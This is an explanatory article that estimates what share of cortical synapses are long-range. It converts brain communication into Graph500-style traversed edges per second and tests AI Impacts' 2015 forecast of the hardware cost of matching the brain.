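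Bodor and colleagues also found that an axon's targets change with distance from the cell body. Close to the cell body, nearly 80% of the synapses were on inhibitory neurons, but 0.75 mm along the axon only 20% were. Ten of the 12 cells sent branches into a neighbouring visual area, where most of their synapses were on excitatory neurons. Those synapses are long-range by the definition based on areas, even though they lie in the same small block of tissue as the cell bodies.

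Counting each pair of connected neurons once, instead of every synapse, would make the long-range share of the 12 cells' output somewhat larger. On average, each cell formed 1.9 synapses with an inhibitory neuron it contacted and 1.1 with an excitatory one, and the inhibitory contacts are mostly local.

### Why a cubic millimetre isn't enough

With an electron microscope, researchers can see synapses directly and don't have to infer them from cell counts. The mouse dataset is known as a cubic millimetre, but it measures about 0.52 by 1.10 by 0.82 mm, which is closer to half that volume, and contains around 80,000 neurons. It works much better for measuring the long-range share of outgoing connections than of incoming ones.

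A synapse's target can usually be identified by following the dendrite to its cell body, because dendrites are short. Bodor and colleagues studied 12 cells that formed 5,525 synapses, and matched 88% of those synapses to a target neuron whose cell body was inside the block. Identifying the source is harder because it requires following the axon back to its cell body, and the axon may be centimetres long. No point in the block is more than 0.26 mm from the nearest cut face. An axon that enters through a cut face could belong to a neuron just beyond it or to one in the other hemisphere, and the images look the same in both cases.

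Without a view of the cell body, assigning an incoming axon to a source by its thickness or the kinds of cells it contacts would be a guess. Reimann, Bolaños-Puchet and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part I, anatomy)*, say that reconstructions of this kind cover only a small fraction of a cortical neuron's inputs and that the sources of the axons from outside are a matter of speculation.

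They built a computer model of a larger piece of cortex. It covers most of the rat's primary somatosensory cortex, which handles touch, and has 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. It includes connections within and between the modelled regions, and inputs from the thalamus. They placed reconstructed neurons in a digital atlas and used separate rules to predict nearby connections and those between regions. The model can show which wiring patterns are consistent with the known shapes of neurons, but it can't measure the long-range share, because the strength of the connections between regions is one of its inputs.

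The model does show how much axon is missing when most axons from outside the modeled tissue are left out. Its dendrites fill 23–47% of the tissue, close to the measured 26–46%, but its axons fill only 2–11%, against a measured 17–24%. Even the highest of these axon figures is more than a third below the lowest measurement. Reimann and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the many axons that arrive from other parts of the cortex and from below it.

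That gap doesn't measure the long-range share of synapses, because some of the missing axon may belong to local neurons. Most of the reconstructions came from slices and didn't capture the details of axons beyond 1 mm from the cell. The gap is also measured in volume, and a thick axon fills more space than a thin one with the same number of synapses.

### The estimates side by side

The table below gives the share of connections that come from outside each boundary. The macaque rows and the human row all depend on tracing experiments by the same group.

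| Species | Boundary | What is counted | Share from outside | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, visual cortex | Column 0.2 mm across | Excitatory synapses near the axis | 92% | Stepanyants and colleagues |
| Cat, visual cortex | Column 0.8 mm across | Excitatory synapses near the axis | 76% | Stepanyants and colleagues |
| Macaque, visual cortex | Column under 1 mm² of surface | Synapses, from a model | 50% | Schmidt and colleagues |
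| Macaque, visual cortex | Cortical area | Synapses, from a model | 21% | Schmidt and colleagues |
| Macaque, eight areas | Cortical area | Source neurons, one hemisphere | 19% | *Weight consistency* |
| Macaque, eight areas | Cortical area and its neighbours | Source neurons, one hemisphere | 3% (4% with input from below the cortex) | *Weight consistency* |
| Human | Cortical area | Synapses, scaled from macaque neurons | 14% | *Multi-scale spiking network model* |

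## Converting the figures into traversed edges per second

Converting a share of synapses into an amount of traffic requires knowing how often signals cross those synapses. AI Impacts did this conversion for the whole brain in 2015, giving the result in traversed edges per second (TEPS).

The formula counts each synapse once, however long the fibre leading to it, so doubling the length of every axon would leave the total unchanged. The wiring does affect the resources a machine needs to deliver the signals.

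### What the benchmark measures

TEPS is the unit of Graph500, a ranking of supercomputers that first appeared in 2010. Graph500's organisers argued that existing benchmarks gave little useful information about how well a machine handles large, tangled sets of data, because designers had built supercomputers for physics simulations. Their test uses a graph, which is a set of points (vertices) joined by links (edges):

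1. The computer generates a random list of edges and builds a graph from it.
2. It picks 64 vertices at random as starting points.
3. From each one it runs a breadth-first search. It visits every vertex linked to the start, then every vertex linked to those, and so on until it finds no new ones.
4. It checks the routes it found. The number of edges divided by the search time gives the TEPS.

The links are random but not evenly spread. According to RIKEN, the Japanese institute that runs the supercomputer Fugaku, a few vertices have very many links and most have only a few, as in a social network.

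Supercomputers that are fast at arithmetic aren't always fast at traversing edges. In MEXT's *スパコンランキングの結果概要* (2026), a summary of supercomputer rankings from Japan's science ministry, the University of Tokyo's Wisteria is tenth on the June 2026 Graph500 list but 99th on the main list for arithmetic. Owners choose whether to enter their machines, so some of that gap may be because faster machines were never entered in Graph500.

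### The 2015 conversion

A brain can't run the benchmark, so AI Impacts counted how many synapses pass on a signal each second. It multiplied the number of synapses by the average rate at which neurons fire spikes, the electrical pulses that travel down axons:

TEPS = synapses × spikes per second = (1.8–3.2 × 10^14) × (0.1–2) = 0.18–6.4 × 10^14

The conversion gives 18 to 640 trillion TEPS. The top of the range is about 36 times the bottom, mostly because the firing rate varies by a factor of 20, while the synapse count varies by a factor of less than 2. A better measurement of firing rates would therefore narrow the estimate much more than a better count of synapses would.

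AI Impacts described the result as a lower bound on the communication needed to simulate a brain in enough detail to include its connections and firing. The result excludes signals within a single neuron.

### Testing the assumptions

The formula counts one spike arriving at one synapse as one traversed edge. This would be wrong if a spike conveyed much more information, for instance through its exact timing. One of the page's authors expected the difference to be less than about twofold, because finer timing adds information only slowly. That seems reasonable. If a neuron fires once a second and the timing matters to the nearest millisecond, a spike conveys about 10 bits, and halving the time step adds only one more bit. By comparison, identifying a single vertex in a graph of 2.2 trillion takes 41 bits.

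A breadth-first search needs only one route to each vertex, so an efficient program can skip many of the links to vertices it has already reached, but those links still count toward the computer's Graph500 score. A simulated spike has to take effect at every synapse, so the score probably overstates how many spikes the computer could deliver.

The formula also assumes that the average firing rate of neurons is the average rate at synapses. Suppose half of all neurons have 15,000 outgoing synapses and fire 0.2 times a second, while the other half have 5,000 and fire 1.8 times a second. Multiplying the averages, 10,000 synapses and one spike per second, gives 10,000 synapse events per neuron per second, but the true figure is 6,000. If the busier neurons had more synapses instead of fewer, the formula would give too low a figure. AI Impacts acknowledged this problem and suggested that someone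 investigate it. It also affects the long-range figure, because neurons with long axons may fire more or less often than the rest.

The most important assumption about the wiring is that the mix of short and long links makes little difference. AI Impacts gave two reasons for it. First, ten linked vertices with ten links each behave much like one vertex with about ninety links, so it matters little that a neuron has thousands of links and a benchmark vertex only 32. Second, the work needed for a search should grow roughly as the number of edges times its logarithm. A graph made up mostly of local clusters resembles a smaller graph, so it should need only slightly less work per edge.

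Published scores make the second argument hard to accept. The top machine in Graph500's *November 2025 Green* (2025), a list that ranks small-graph searches by energy efficiency, is a single 64-core node that searched a graph of 67 million vertices at 1.8 trillion TEPS. Fugaku reached 204 trillion TEPS on Graph500's main list, but it used 152,064 nodes with 48 cores each, so each node averaged only 1.3 billion. Its graph had about 130,000 times as many vertices. By AI Impacts' rule, an edge in the larger graph should take about 1.6 times as much work to traverse, but the small machine was about 1,400 times as fast per node. Differences in processors and software account for some of that gap, but it is hard to explain one so large without communication.

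By 2018, AI Impacts itself had warned in an article on the brain's fibres that the benchmark's graphs "may not be very representative of connectivity patterns in the brain". A machine could exploit the difference by storing neighbouring neurons together.

Graph size is less of an obstacle than it used to be. Fugaku's graph had 8.8 trillion vertices and, at the benchmark's usual 16 edges per vertex, about 140 trillion edges, compared with the brain's 180 to 320 trillion synapses.

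### The long-range part

Multiplying the brain's TEPS by the long-range share of synapses gives the long-range traffic. The table does this with 14%, the share modellers obtained by scaling macaque data to the human brain, and with 3%, the proportion of macaque source neurons that lie beyond the neighbouring areas. The last row instead counts spikes on the 2.43 billion axons that Rosen and Halgren estimated from brain scans. All the long-range rows were calculated here from published figures, and none were proposed by the researchers themselves.

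| What one counts | Events per second |
|---|---|
| All synapses in the brain | 18–640 trillion |
| Synapses with input from outside the cortical area (14%) | 2.5–90 trillion |
| Synapses with input from beyond the neighbouring areas (3%) | 0.5–19 trillion |
| Spikes on axons between cortical areas | 0.2–5 billion |

The middle rows apply shares measured in the cortex to a count of synapses in the whole brain, but this makes little difference. The density that Tang and colleagues measured gives about 165 trillion synapses in the human cortex. The density used in *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex*, 660 million per cubic millimetre, gives about 390 trillion. With these cortex-only totals, the 14% row becomes 2.3 to 110 trillion traversed edges per second.

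Long-range synapses may be stronger or more numerous than that model first assumed. Only a greater number would raise the traffic, because each synapse counts as one edge regardless of its strength.

### One message, ten thousand copies

The last row is smaller than the 14% row by a factor of 10,000 to 18,000, because a spike travels along the axon once and divides only where the axon branches. If 2.43 billion axons supply 14% of the brain's synapses, each axon must form 10,000 to 18,000 synapses outside its home area.

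The distant branches of each long-range axon would need roughly as many synapses as an average cortical neuron forms in total, which is about 10,000 to 24,000 by the densities above. This is plausible, because long-range axons in mice can have many times as much fibre as local ones. Some of the 14% also comes from below the cortex, from axons that are not among the 2.43 billion. But even if each axon formed only 2,000 distant synapses, counting synapses would still overstate the number of long-distance messages by a factor of 2,000.

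A computer can copy the brain's method by sending one message that names the neuron that fired and having the receiving processor look up which synapses that neuron supplies. Four bytes are enough to give each of 2.43 billion axons its own number, so the messages between areas would need about 1 to 20 gigabytes per second. Sending a separate six-byte message to each long-range synapse would need about 15 to 540 terabytes per second. These figures cover only the volume of data, and a machine running at the brain's speed would also have to deliver every message on time.

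If a signal travels each stretch of axon once and is copied only where the axon branches, the distance that all spikes cover in a second is the total length of axon times the firing rate. If all neurons also fire equally often, the long-range share of that distance equals the long-range share of axon length, which is a little over 20% on AI Impacts' figures. The share would be much larger in a machine that copied each signal at the source and sent every synapse its own message over the full distance. At 65 mm for a long-range synapse and 0.68 mm for a local one, the 14% of synapses that are long-range would then account for 94% of the distance.

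The saving shrinks when an axon's targets are spread over several processors, because the machine must send a copy of the message to each processor. With 100 processors per axon, it would send 24 to 490 billion messages a second, still less than a hundredth of the synapse count.

For a computer, the important boundary is the edge of a processor, which need not match the edge of a cortical area. The human cortex model represents each area by a column under one square millimetre of surface, with about 100,000 neurons and 1.3 billion modelled synapses. At four bytes per synapse, a column needs about 5 gigabytes. The common version of the H100, a graphics processor (GPU) widely used for AI, has 80 gigabytes of memory and could hold about 16 columns. An average area on the model's map would contain about 2,300 columns and fill more than 140 GPUs. Much of the traffic that anatomists call local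 would therefore also run between processors.

Existing simulations often leave some of this traffic out. In the human cortex model, random signals replace all input from outside its columns. The article on that model describes an earlier simulation of all 86 billion of the brain's neurons, which had far fewer synapses per neuron than a real brain and was therefore much easier to run than its neuron count suggests. According to the article, cutting synapses in this way probably also changes the correlations between neurons' activity.

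### How the 2015 forecast fared

When AI Impacts published its estimate, the record was 23.8 trillion TEPS, set by the American supercomputer Sequoia in November 2014 and just inside the low end of the brain's estimated range. At 26 cents an hour per billion TEPS, matching the brain would have cost $4,700 to $170,000 an hour. AI Impacts was unsure how fast TEPS per dollar would grow, but guessed tenfold every four years. At that rate, the cost would fall to $100 an hour, roughly that of a well-paid person, in about 7 to 13 years, or between 2022 and 2028.

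Computers have since moved well into the brain's range. Fugaku reached 103 trillion TEPS in 2020, and RIKEN (2025) reported about 204 trillion in June 2025. NVIDIA then announced 410 trillion TEPS for a machine with 8,192 H100s, which took first place on the November 2025 list. At that speed, searching its test graph of 35 trillion edges takes less than a tenth of a second. MEXT still listed the machine first in June 2026, ahead of China's LineShine and Fugaku. NVIDIA's score is 23 times the bottom of AI Impacts' range for the brain and about two thirds of the top.

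The price forecast seems to have been less accurate. The record works out at 50 billion TEPS per GPU, so matching the brain would take about 360 GPUs at the bottom of its range and 12,800 at the top. To meet the target of $100 an hour, each GPU would have to cost 28 cents an hour at the bottom of the range and less than one cent at the top. Assuming a round $2 an hour per GPU, matching the brain costs about $720 to $26,000 an hour. That is a six- to sevenfold fall from the 2015 price, whereas tenfold growth every four years would have cut the price about 400-fold by November 2025. On these assumptions, the early end of the forecast was wrong, and the late end would need another 250-fold fall by 2028.

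A record-setting machine isn't necessarily the cheapest source of TEPS, though. The single node at the top of Graph500's energy list used 83 watts. In theory, ten of these nodes would match the bottom of the brain's range and about 350 would match the top, drawing at most 29 kilowatts. The forecast may well have come true for small graphs, but that node's graph had only about a billion edges, fewer than one column of the human cortex model has.

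Better software also accounts for some of the progress. Fugaku's score doubled between 2020 and 2025 on the same machine, so the price per TEPS depends partly on the software.

Memory may be a tighter limit than communication. The 360 GPUs that match the bottom of the brain's TEPS range could store about 29 terabytes, but 180 trillion synapses at four bytes each would need 720 terabytes. Holding the whole brain in GPU memory would take 9,000 to 16,000 GPUs, which would cost $18,000 to $32,000 an hour at the same assumed price. AI Impacts argued for using TEPS partly because an estimated 10% or more of the brain's energy goes to communication, but it cautioned that a machine with a different design might have a different limit.
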